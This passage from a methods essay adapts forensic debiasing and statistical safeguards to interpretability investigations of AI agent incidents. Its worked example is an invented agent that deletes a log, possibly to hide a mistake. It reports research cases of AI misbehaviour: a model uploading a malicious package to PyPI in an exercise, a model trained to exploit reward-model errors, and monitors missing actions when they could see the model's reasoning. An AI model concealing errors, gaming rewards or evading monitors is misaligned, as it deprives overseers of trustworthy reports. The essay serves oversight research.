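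In the log case, someone might use a worksheet to rate the summary "agent destroyed evidence" 5 for biasing power, 1 for objectivity and 1 for relevance to labelling features. With these invented ratings, the analyst should not see the summary until the end, if at all. The list of commands the agent ran is also easy to place, because it is objective and highly relevant. The agent's own written reasoning is much harder. It may be the most relevant text in the file, but it is also an account by the party under investigation, and could bias the analyst towards a finding of guilt or innocence depending on what the agent wrote.

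Whoever fills in the worksheet has to read the information. CSAFE recommends filling it in before the information reaches the analyst, but says the method is still effective at any point in the analyst's work. That seems optimistic when analysts fill in the worksheet themselves. They can tell readers of their report what they knew, which is valuable, but they can't forget it. A laboratory that wants to keep the information from its analysts therefore needs a case manager to fill in the worksheet.

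### Does the order make any difference?

The evidence that sequencing improves decisions is thin, and two studies that tested it found no benefit. Critics raised this problem as soon as the DNA proposal appeared. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, replied that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, so nobody would know whether the new procedure had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at the Canada Border Services Agency, then reviewed the eight studies that Krane and colleagues had cited as evidence of bias in other forensic fields and pointed out that four had used students. A study of 180 mental health experts had found no significant bias. Ostrum also warned that a remedy introduced before anyone understood the problem might do more harm than the problem.

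Ostrum was right that the evidence was mixed. In Dror and Charlton's experiment, six fingerprint examiners had between them 24 opportunities to abandon an earlier match and 24 to abandon an earlier exclusion. They abandoned five matches but only one exclusion. Krane and colleagues answered that one false match in 48 decisions would still be far too many in a criminal justice system, and that the pressure in real casework is usually to find a match.

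They also defended one of the student studies, which was about handwriting. Four of its twelve part-time students turned out to be document examiners whom courts had already accepted as experts, and the other eight had finished their training. Six of the twelve received potentially biasing information and writing samples from a single suspect, and four of them wrongly concluded that he had forged the signatures on three cheques. The other six received samples from three suspects without that information, and all of them correctly eliminated all three. This result favours hiding background information, but the groups also differed in the number of suspects, and having three to choose from may have made the second group more careful even without the masking.

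Krane and colleagues argued that laboratories should adopt sequential unmasking without waiting for better data, because it cost virtually nothing. Their advice was "When in doubt, sequentially unmask." This is reasonable for a DNA laboratory, which can often just hold back the suspect's profile for a day, but less persuasive for model internals, where masking the evidence takes a lot of work.

A later study, *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), tested the order directly. After some instruction, 308 members of the public judged how likely a fictional offender was to commit another crime, with the help of a standard scoring tool. Some saw only the information the tool required. Others also saw irrelevant details about the case, either before or after using the tool. These details biased their judgements, and the bias was just as large when the details came afterwards.

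Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who helped develop the expanded procedure and its worksheet, objected that a proper application would have excluded the irrelevant details instead of postponing them. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere replied that experts in psychological assessment have little guidance about what counts as relevant, so they probably use irrelevant information often. An investigator reading an AI agent's transcript also has little guidance about which details are relevant.

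Another of Kukucka and Quigley-McBride's objections seems more damaging. After using the tool, every participant learned what score it should have given. Oberlader and Verschuere did this so that everyone would start from the same score. But sequencing is supposed to keep irrelevant details from distorting the scoring, and the feedback corrected any such distortion in every group. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether sequencing protects the first reading of the evidence. It does show that people who know the correct score can still let irrelevant details change their final judgement.

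*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* examined deaths from a single gunshot wound. Participants used autopsy findings and information about the circumstances to decide the manner of death, such as suicide or homicide. They relied more on the circumstances, and those who saw the autopsy findings first changed their conclusions to fit what they learned later. The researchers suggest that order has little effect when the physical evidence is either very weak or very clear. The physical evidence in the gunshot cases was weak, so participants may have been sensible to change their conclusions.

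A feature's label is usually weak evidence. An analyst who labels a feature "discretion" and then learns about the botched database change may well switch to "concealment", even if the evidence was presented in a carefully chosen order. The stronger argument for sequencing is that it leaves a record showing that the analyst chose "discretion" from the activations alone and "concealment" after reading the incident report.

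### A procedure for the deleted log

The following procedure adapts these forensic methods to the log case. It is only a proposal, and no experiment has shown that it makes analysts of model internals more accurate. It needs a case manager and two analysts who have not heard about the incident.

1. The case manager takes charge of the incident report, the saved model and the transcript, and does none of the interpretation. The manager writes the question in neutral words, such as "what contributed to this command?", and selects the features to examine by a rule fixed in advance.
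2. The manager collects, say, nine transcripts in which the same agent deleted files harmlessly, adds the incident transcript, and gives all ten random codes.
3. The labelling analyst receives the selected features, identified only by number and mixed with decoys that were inactive in the incident. For each one, the analyst reads passages from unrelated text that activate it strongly, moderately and weakly, then writes down a label, the best alternative label and a level of confidence.
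4. The ranking analyst receives the strength of each numbered feature at the delete command in each of the ten transcripts, with no labels and no text. This analyst ranks the transcripts on each feature and notes any transcript that stands out.
5. The manager combines the labels with the rankings. Both analysts separately record which explanations the results support for each coded transcript, and how strongly.
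6. The manager releases the text of all ten transcripts, up to and including the delete command, without saying which one is the incident. The analysts record any change to a label or an explanation, together with the reason.
7. The manager identifies the incident and tells the analysts about the botched change. They record their changes again.
8. Other people's conclusions, including the summary that says "agent destroyed evidence", come last. If an analyst wants to change a judgement that he or she had called confident, somebody who has not seen the context reviews the change.

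Step 3 includes decoys because a list of features can itself reveal the suspicion. If all twelve features concern secrecy, the labelling analyst will guess what the investigation is about. The ten coded transcripts work like an evidence line-up, in which, according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, an examiner has to pick out the right reference sample from among foils. An analyst who has only one transcript and knows that it ended badly will almost certainly find something sinister in it. With ten, the analyst has to commit to which one looks sinister before learning which one caused harm.

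Suppose the labelling analyst calls the invented feature "keeping something private", with high confidence, and the incident transcript ranks fourth out of ten for how strongly it activates the feature. At step 7 both analysts learn that the deleted log recorded a mistake, and the labelling analyst now wants to call the feature "hiding wrongdoing". That may be a better label, but the feature has not changed since step 3, and three harmless clean-ups activated it more strongly than the incident did. Without the record, the final report might say only that a feature for hiding wrongdoing was active when the agent deleted the log.

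The procedure is hard to staff. Few people can do this work, and those at the company that owns the agent will probably have heard about the incident already. An outside analyst would solve that problem if the company were willing to share its model. The case manager could also bias the results, because they know the whole story and choose the harmless transcripts and the decoys. A manager who picked nine very dull clean-ups would make the incident stand out on almost any feature. Choosing transcripts at random from the company's records would be safer, but they might differ from the incident in length or subject, which would help the analysts guess which one was the incident.

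### What masking takes away

The hardest problem is that an analyst often can't tell what a feature was responding to without reading the transcript. A DNA analyst can interpret a crime sample without seeing the suspect's profile because the sample exists independently of it. But a feature's activity at the delete command depends on the text the model had processed up to that point. A feature labeled "concealment" might have been active because the agent was hiding something, or because the file's name contained the word "private".

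Forensic scientists have faced a milder form of this problem. Dror and colleagues noted in a 2015 letter that the evidence itself can carry biasing information, as when a handwriting examiner can't help reading what a threatening note says. But the examiner is studying the shape of the writing and could in principle do without its meaning, whereas most of the features that matter in an incident are about meaning. The crime scene may be a closer comparison, since the expanded procedure would have investigators form an impression of the scene before they hear anything about the case. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on how investigators examine scenes, concludes that it is still unclear how to do this in practice.

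The case manager could hide only part of the material. The table compares five ways to do this. Its entries come from reasoning about how the tools work, not from experiments.

| What the analyst sees | What stays hidden | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature numbers and strengths | Nearly everything about the case | The analyst can rank transcripts but can't say what a feature was responding to |
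| Labels and strengths, without text | The wording of the transcript | Labels such as "log files" and "error" reveal the topic, and the analyst can't check them against the text |
| The last few words before the measured token | Earlier events and most of the agent's reasoning | The feature may be responding to something much further back |
| The transcript with names and details disguised | Which incident it is | The text no longer matches what the model read |
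| The full transcript up to the delete command | The later discovery and everybody's opinion of it | The analyst may notice the botched change and guess the rest |

Seeing labels without any text may be the worst of these. The labels are the least reliable part of the evidence, and an analyst who sees only a list of them may be tempted to invent a story connecting them. It is safer to show only numbers for the ranking, then the labels and text close together.

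Disguising suggestive details in the transcript creates a technical problem. If the manager changes "audit log" to "temporary file" and reruns the model, the activations will change too, and the analyst will be studying something other than the incident. If the manager keeps the original activations and disguises only the analyst's copy, a feature that responds to the word "audit" will seem to be active for no reason. The manager also has to decide which details are suggestive, and could easily disguise the one that explains the feature.

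The easiest way to hide something important from the analyst is to provide the full transcript up to the delete command and nothing after it. In most language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. Somebody discovered the botched change a week after the deletion, so the discovery can't have affected the activations, and the analyst doesn't need to know about it to interpret them. Even a small team with no time for decoys or coded transcripts could do this. The protection is limited, because the botched change itself appears earlier in the transcript and an attentive analyst may find it, but no colleague will have already told the analyst that it was the motive.

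An activation verbalizer can undo any of these masks, because its descriptions may reveal what the hidden text was about. They may also suggest wrongdoing. When Anthropic applied a verbalizer to its own models while investigating incidents in 2026, it sometimes described a model as "building a justification for continuing". The researchers noted that the model was writing out an argument at the time, so the description might only have restated the text. An analyst who couldn't see the text would not be able to tell. The case manager should therefore hold back a verbalizer's output until the analyst has the matching part of the transcript.

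### When the analyst is an AI

AI systems already label features and describe activations, and companies also use them to read transcripts, so whether context biases them matters as much as whether it biases people. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises provides some direct evidence on this question.

In the most serious incident, the exercise's instructions told Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that the internet it could see was a simulation. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether the model could recognise the evidence that the internet was real. They showed each tool output, the text returned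 after one of the model's actions, to a separate instance of Mythos 5 without anything that had come before, and asked whether it was evidence of a real system or a simulated one.

The fresh instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as 1% of all actions. (The transcript had more than 1,800 actions, so the percentage presumably refers to a subset.) The model described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%.

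The researchers ran a similar test on an unreleased research model that, in another incident, had spent some time trying to work out whether its internet was real. A separate instance judged each piece of evidence from that period in isolation, and took 66% of the pieces to point to the real internet. In the original transcript, the model had taken 31% to point to the real internet, 38% to point to a simulated one and 24% to be ambiguous, with no position on the remaining 7%.

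These comparisons are not exactly equivalent, because the researchers asked the fresh instances a direct question, while nobody had asked the models in the incidents anything. That difference can't explain the gap for Mythos 5. Even if it would have answered "real" for every output it didn't comment on, the total would be 28%, still far below 79%. The same assumption for the research model gives 38% against 66%. The evidence from that model is weaker, because counting its ambiguous readings as real too raises the figure to 62%, and the gap almost disappears.

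Anthropic also gives no figure for how often fresh instances call the output of a simulated system real. If they do so most of the time, the 79% figure is weak evidence that they can tell real systems from simulated ones, though it would still show that context changed the reading. Some of that context was a false statement from the people running the exercise, and a model that believes its instructions isn't necessarily biased, at least until contrary evidence accumulates. Anthropic ran further experiments to test other explanations of the model's behaviour, but the test with isolated outputs most resembles sequential unmasking.

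Mythos 5 was also judging its own situation while trying to finish a task, which is different from reviewing somebody else's case. In another of Anthropic's tests, an outside reviewer, an AI monitor, read the Mythos 5 transcript. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers hid that reasoning. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

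Hiding an agent's reasoning from whoever reviews its actions would have exposed the previous incident, but it would probably have concealed the research model's. The monitor would have flagged that incident, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. The commands alone may not have shown that anyone was being hurt. A reviewer should therefore judge the actions without the reasoning, record the result, and then read the reasoning and judge again.

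Controlling what the analyst sees is easier when the analyst is an AI rather than a person. Each new instance starts without any memory of the case, so a case manager can show one instance the activations, another the activations and the transcript, and a third everything including the incident summary. Repeating this many times would show how much each piece of information changes the conclusion. The manager could then replace the worksheet's 1-to-5 guess at biasing power with a measurement. If "agent destroyed evidence" changes the label from "discretion" to "concealment" in most runs, the company has learned that its summary biases the analyst, but very little about the feature. Instances of the same model are likely to share the same mistakes, however, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent analysts.

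People who work with AI analysts also need protection from the AI's conclusions. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared an unknown criminal's face with three candidates and saw a similarity score that software had supposedly given each one. The scores were random, but participants thought candidates with higher scores looked more like the criminal. In that task, 74% of participants identified one of the candidates as the criminal, although all of them were presumably innocent. A machine-written label such as "concealment" could influence a human analyst in a similar way, so step 3 of the procedure should hide automatic labels until the analyst has written their own.

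## Choosing which features and circuits to report

An analyst who has heard nothing about the deleted log can still give a misleading account of it, because someone has to choose which features to examine and which results to report. In the procedure above, the case manager made these choices by following a rule fixed in advance. Without such a rule, the analyst makes many small decisions, and knowledge of the case can influence any of them.

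### Eight decisions

The table lists the decisions in the order an analyst would usually face them. Its options for the log case are invented. A feature dictionary is the list of features that an autoencoder has learned.

| Decision | Reasonable options in the log case |
|---|---|
| Transcript | The run that deleted the log, all the agent's runs that day, or every run that deleted a file |
| Token | The start of the delete command, the name of the log file, or the last word before the command |
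| Layer | Early, middle or late in the network |
| Feature dictionary | A small general one, a large general one, or one trained on agents' transcripts |
| Threshold | Any activity at all, activity in the top 1% for that feature, or the 50 most active features |
| Pruning | Keep the connections that carry 50%, 80% or 95% of the estimated influence |
| Label | "Concealment", "discretion" or "private files" |
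| Example shown | The passage with the strongest activity, a typical passage, or one that resembles the incident |

If an analyst chooses among three options at each of eight steps, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible analyses. Many would lead to similar reports, but an analyst who suspects a cover-up needs only one that makes "concealment" central, and could arrive at it without feeling dishonest.

The choice of layer and dictionary can determine which explanations are available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tools on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. One of the trained model's habits was adding chocolate to recipes, because it had learned that reward models give such recipes higher scores. Verbalizers trained on a layer just before the middle of the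 network mentioned reward models, while those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the individual habits but not reward models. An autoencoder trained on general text found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model. An investigator with only the later layer or that autoencoder might have reported a harmless habit of adding chocolate.

Expectations also influence where an investigator searches. In the same study, AI agents investigated the model with various tools, including a search of its training data. The documents that would have answered the question were in the text from the first stage of training. Agents that could search only that text did better than agents that could search everything. The researchers' explanation is that the agents assumed misbehaviour came from the later stages, so they searched there when they could.

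Choosing tokens is difficult too. To measure whether a model suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the verbalizer's description of any of them mentioned a test. They call this rule arbitrary. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the rule detected suspicion less often than the model stated it, because the statements were a small part of a very long response and the random tokens mostly missed them. Picking tokens by hand would avoid this problem, but it would let an analyst keep looking until one seemed incriminating.

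### How often harmless transcripts look alarming

Suppose that 200 features in a dictionary have alarming labels, such as "concealment", "sabotage" and "lying", and the analyst sets each feature's threshold so that only 1% of harmless transcripts exceed it. If the features are independent, about 87% of harmless transcripts will exceed at least one threshold (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The average harmless transcript will exceed two.

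An analyst who finds a feature above its threshold in the incident transcript can truthfully write that the feature passes this threshold in only 1% of harmless transcripts. Readers will probably take this as strong evidence, although the analyst would have found at least one such feature in most harmless transcripts too.

Real features are not independent. Several may respond to secrecy in slightly different ways and tend to be active together. If the 200 features formed 20 independent groups of ten, and the ten in each group always passed their thresholds together, only about 18% of harmless transcripts (1 − 0.99²⁰) would show anything alarming. If all 200 always passed together, the figure would be 1%. If they tended to pass on different transcripts, it could be as high as 100%.

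The average number of alarming features per transcript is two in all of these cases, so this kind of dependence makes false alarms rarer but more impressive. With the 20 groups, every false alarm involves at least ten features, which an analyst might present as separate findings that support one another.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to correct for multiple comparisons, divides the false-alarm rate the analyst will accept by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5% and 200 features, each feature gets 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025, so its threshold must be high enough that only one harmless transcript in 4,000 exceeds it. No more than 5% of harmless transcripts will then exceed any feature's threshold, however the features are related. But the analyst needs many thousands of harmless transcripts to set these thresholds, and may miss a feature that contributed to the incident because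 the thresholds are so high.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, instead of the chance of making any false finding. For each feature, the analyst calculates a p-value, the probability that a harmless transcript would activate it at least as strongly as the incident did. The analyst then sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the expected share below 10%, the analyst finds the last p-value that is no larger than its cutoff, which is its position × 0.10 ÷ 200, and reports the feature it belongs to, along with all those earlier in the list. The cutoff is 0.0005 for the first position and 0.005 for the tenth. The usual guarantee covers independent features and some forms of positive dependence, but not every form of dependence.

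A third method measures the dependence directly. The analyst puts all 200 features on a common scale and records the single highest score in each harmless transcript. The incident counts as unusual only if its highest score exceeds 95% of those scores. Because the features in each transcript stay together, the comparison already accounts for any tendency of features to be active at the same time, and a few hundred transcripts may be enough.

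All these corrections require a complete count of the tests. If the analyst tried ten tokens at each of three layers before settling on one combination, there were 6,000 tests instead of 200, and the Bonferroni threshold should be about one in 120,000. An analyst who forgets the abandoned attempts will use a threshold 30 times too lenient. Even with the right threshold, passing the test doesn't show that "concealment" is the right name for a feature.

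### Running the analysis on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. This happened because the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a form of the same problem that such a correction often can't solve.

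The paper's main remedy is the null test, which means running the full analysis where the claimed mechanism cannot exist, to see whether it still reports one. The researchers began with BERT, an older language model, and trained a probe on each layer to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They then made 100 copies of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about films or language, and trained the same kind of probe on each copy. To compare them, they calculated

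p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) ÷ (1 + number of random copies).

With 100 copies the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and 20 copies are enough to get below the usual 0.05.

Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. Without that comparison, many researchers would have taken the probes' accuracy as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. A random network still produces different activations for different words, so a probe can learn which patterns go with "wonderful" and which with "awful". The probes' success therefore shows that the information was in the text, but not whether BERT had done anything with it. The later layers did have a growing advantage over the random copies, so the result is not good evidence that BERT ignores sentiment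 either.

Other findings partly survived the test. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in BERT's middle layers. For another model, Pythia-160m, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, which suggests that it had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

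In the log case, a null test could show whether a "concealment" finding comes from the words in the transcript. The investigators would randomise a copy of the agent's network, run it on the incident transcript, and repeat the search for features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes earlier findings that sparse autoencoders can produce apparently interpretable features from random networks. If a feature from the randomised copy was also labelled "concealment" and was active at the delete command, the label would probably reflect phrases such as "audit log", since a random network could not be hiding a mistake.

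Training a new autoencoder for every random copy would take a lot of compute, so the paper suggests lighter null tests, such as randomising a few layers or shuffling the labels on a probe's training examples. These test slightly different things, so investigators should report which one they used. The paper also calls this kind of test a low bar. A feature that passes probably depends on something the model learned, but a model has to learn to tidy up just as it has to learn to conceal, so a pass doesn't help investigators decide between rival explanations.

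Investigators could test the human part of the work in the same way, by shuffling the labels in the attribution graph for the delete command and asking an analyst who doesn't know about the shuffling to explain the deletion. If that explanation is as fluent and confident as the original, the original's fluency is no evidence that it is true. This suggestion is untested, but trying it would take very little work.

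### Examples that look convincing

Suppose a feature is active in 100,000 passages and the analyst names it after reading the 20 that activate it most. Those 20 may have something in common that the other 99,980 do not. For example, they might all be about cover-ups while most of the rest are about passwords and surprise parties. The top passages also depend on the collection of text, which might contain no spy novels, for instance. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which the activity of single neurons in BERT can falsely seem to encode a concept.

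The feature may also have been much less active in the incident than in any of the top passages. The analyst in the log case should therefore read passages where the feature was about as active as it was on the delete command, since these best show what it usually responds to at that level.

Attribution graphs raise a similar problem because an investigator can draw many graphs of one incident by starting from different tokens or pruning differently. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of producing a satisfying graph, roughly the rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported across their prompts, eight attempts would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one. Attempts on the same incident would not be independent, and a satisfying graph may well be correct. But a reader who sees only that graph can't tell how many attempts it took.

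The best evidence on how misleading a few good examples can be comes from genomics, where researchers can check explanations against known answers. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics. They checked 100 by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time. Of the 3,575 papers, 86% used only one interpretability method, and nearly half judged the results by eye. Most reported one to three successful examples, typically without saying whether the researchers had looked at others.

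Zhou and colleagues then tested five methods on models that predict where certain proteins attach to DNA. Laboratory experiments had already located the attachment sites in more than 88,000 of the DNA sequences. For each sequence, the researchers scored the overlap between the real site and the stretch that a method marked as most important, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

For the protein CTCF, whose sites are long and distinctive, every method had a median overlap above 0.5 on the model the paper covers in most detail. For the proteins SP1 and TBP, the great majority of sequences scored close to zero with every method. The researchers had chosen the protein MAX as another easy case, but its median overlap was only 0.2 to 0.4.

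Successful examples were still easy to find. SP1 had 1,808 sequences with a known site, so a method that worked on only one in a hundred would give a researcher 18 good pictures to choose from. Zhou and colleagues show a success next to a failure from the same method. In the success, the peak falls exactly on the attachment site, and a reader who saw only that picture would have no reason to doubt the method.

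These methods mark important letters in a DNA sequence and do not name features inside a language model, so the percentages don't apply to incident investigations. Some of the errors may also have come from the models, which could have relied on the DNA's general composition instead of the attachment site. The genomics researchers had laboratory results to compare with their explanations, but nobody has a similar record of what the agent was doing when it deleted the log. This makes it harder to notice that a good example is unrepresentative.

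### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, has a neuron (a single unit of the network) that is active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers including Nick Cammarata took this neuron as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay published on 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that he and others had misread it.

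Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes push its activity the other way.

The new label is better supported than the old one because it predicts how the neuron will respond to other images. Someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would have no reason to expect it to respond to flames, and might expect it to respond to a round-faced cat. Images that don't activate the neuron are as useful as those that do. An analyst could test the label "concealment" the same way, by predicting which of 50 unfamiliar passages will activate the feature and then checking. The passages should include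 cover-ups that don't mention files and routine deletions that hide nothing.

In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. With newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For a more recent model, Qwen3-32B, his estimate is roughly 90% of "neuron poles", a count that appears to treat a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He calls the language-model results preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

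The replies ranged from very enthusiastic to dismissive. An OpenAI employee wrote that people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked to him like neurons with more than one meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called the work a solid contribution but warned that the rise from 1.7% to 90% was not a like-for-like comparison. The two figures come from different models, and the tools changed in between.

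Nanda's complaint about loose definitions matters a good deal in an investigation, because a broad enough label will fit almost any set of passages. The label "keeping something from somebody" would fit passages about cover-ups, passwords, surprise parties and tact, and an analyst could fairly say that the feature has one main meaning. But the company wants to know whether the agent was hiding its mistake, and it can't tell that from such a broad label. If the analyst narrows the label to "concealment" for the final report, the evidence for the broad label doesn't support the narrower one.

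Nanda also pointed out that a good account of one neuron may leave out what it does together with others. In his joking example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. Similarly, in the log case, features for "old files", "error" and "remove" could each have an innocent and accurate label while together producing a cover-up. A search for sinister labels would then miss the cover-up.

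### Explanations that arrive as sentences

An analyst using an activation verbalizer no longer chooses a label, but must still decide which sentences to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the false claims tend to be plausible. For example, the verbalizer's description of a text about Korean historical records falsely claimed that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of Korean royal annals. An error like this is hard to notice because it fits the subject. In the log case, a false statement that the agent had "noticed the failed database change" would fit just as well.

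The researchers found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, or if deleting it makes it harder for the second model to rebuild the original activation. The second sign is unreliable for individual claims. The researchers found both signs by studying claims about the text the model had read, so they may not work for claims about what a model intends.

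Some versions of the tool answer questions about an activation, so an investigator's suspicion can influence the answer through the wording of the question. When the researchers reworded their questions slightly, accuracy shifted by as much as ten percentage points in either direction. One of their examples compares "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which already contains an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the errors of these versions harder to interpret than those of an ordinary verbalizer, because the tool can build a false answer around the question. An investigator should therefore either avoid leading questions such as "Was the agent hiding its mistake?" or ask several opposing questions and report all the answers.

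Verbalizers can still provide useful leads. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word did not cause the switch.

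Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to five different languages. They counted how often the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user really spoke that language.

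This led the researchers to suspect that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while the matching responses were left in the original language, which would teach a model to look for hints of a user's "real" language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

The case is persuasive mainly because of that last step. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested a hypothesis that predicted a specific and unusual defect, and the researchers could have looked for that defect and not found it. A count of language names also leaves less room for interpretation than a selection of striking quotations. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the behaviour.

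An investigator could do the same with the deleted log by searching the training data. If a verbalizer's output mentions hiding an error, the data might contain tasks in which a model earned a high score after deleting the record of a failure. But training data is so large that a vague search will find support for nearly anything. The investigator should write down what would count as a match before searching, and should search just as hard for examples that taught the model to clear old logs.

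### Why an auditor may not notice

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that an outside auditor could detect cherry-picking after a company's analysts have freely chosen what to report. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed a model's decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned more". Usually many changes would have reversed the decision, and the lender chooses which one to reveal.

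Under their strict definition, the lender must have a rule for ranking the possible explanations, and any explanation other than the top-ranked one is cherry-picked. In one of their examples, a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 has applied for a loan. One possible explanation changes her income to €28,000 and her gender to male. Another changes her income to €26,000, her job to permanent and her age to 31. Under a rule that prefers the fewest changes, the first ranks higher because it makes two changes rather than three. It also reveals that the model takes gender into account, so the lender would rather not disclose it.

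The lender can hide the problem by changing the rule. Suppose it now claims to prefer the explanation closest to the applicant's real circumstances. It measures distance by putting income and age on a scale from 0 to 1 and counting a change of gender or job type as 1. The distance is √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044 for the explanation with gender and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025 for the one without it. The explanation that omits gender is slightly closer, so the lender can report it under a rule that many experts would accept. An auditor who sees only the new rule will find that the lender followed it.

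Hinns and colleagues also tested whether cherry-picking could be detected at three levels of access, from seeing only the explanations to seeing the full procedure. Detection was extremely limited in practice, and could be hard even with full access. Cherry-picking often changed the standard quality measures less than ordinary variation between legitimate explanations did. They conclude that safeguards should focus on standard procedures and reproducibility instead of later detection.

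Their experiments did not involve features or circuits, and they studied deliberate concealment, whereas an incident analyst may cherry-pick without realising it. But the analyst has at least as many ways to change the ranking. The top feature at the delete command might be "file paths" when features are ranked by activity, "tidying up" when they are ranked by estimated effect on the command, and "concealment" when they are ranked by difference from the average transcript. An auditor with the saved model could reproduce the "concealment" result exactly without learning that the analyst had tried the other two rankings first.

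### A rule fixed before unmasking

The better safeguard is to write the selection rule before anyone sees the results. Psychologists adopted this practice, called preregistration, after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Some interpretability researchers already follow part of this practice. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, chose their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of suppressing those features, so the results could not influence the labels.

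Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with the AI grader that judged their investigating agents. They adjusted its instructions until it agreed with their own marks on 22 reports, then kept the instructions fixed for every run. One adjustment gave credit for evidence from inside the model, which the earlier instructions had undervalued. This change may have been right, but it could also favour the tool they were testing. Readers can judge it only because the researchers reported it.

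For the log case, the rule might contain the following:

1. The measurement uses the first token of the delete command, one named layer and one named dictionary.
2. The analyst ranks features by their estimated effect on the command, with no reference to their labels.
3. The report lists the top 20, including any that are dull or that nobody can interpret.
4. The manager sets aside half of the comparison transcripts, and nobody examines them until the labels and thresholds are final.
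5. Software records every analysis that anyone runs, including the ones they abandon.

The ranking in step 2 needs a formula. As before, fᵢ is a feature's strength and dᵢ its direction. Let g be the gradient, a list showing how much a small increase in each activation would raise the log-probability of the delete command. Then

scoreᵢ = fᵢ × (g · dᵢ)

estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the feature were absent. The analyst ranks features by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, so that features that discouraged the deletion also appear. The formula assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change, which is only roughly true in a neural network, so it may misjudge features with a large effect. It is still a better guide to causes than activity alone.

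Reporting a fixed number of features prevents the analyst from stopping at the most convenient point. If "concealment" ranks third, readers can weigh it against "file paths" and "free space", which rank above it, and "tidying up", which ranks just below. A feature ranked 60th does not appear in the main results, however well it fits the story.

The held-out transcripts show whether a finding applies beyond the material that suggested it, as Angdembay's held-out days did for the insider-threat features. They no longer provide an independent test after somebody has used them to adjust the analysis, so the team should look at them only once. If they all come from a single incident, they can test a label or a threshold but can't show that the explanation would hold for a second incident.

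The team can use the log of attempts to count the tests for any multiple-comparison correction. Readers can also use it to see, for example, that the team drew eight graphs and reported only one. Recording attempts automatically is safer than relying on analysts' memory, because people easily forget analyses that produced nothing useful. The team should also give someone outside the investigation a dated copy of the rule, so that nobody can quietly change it.

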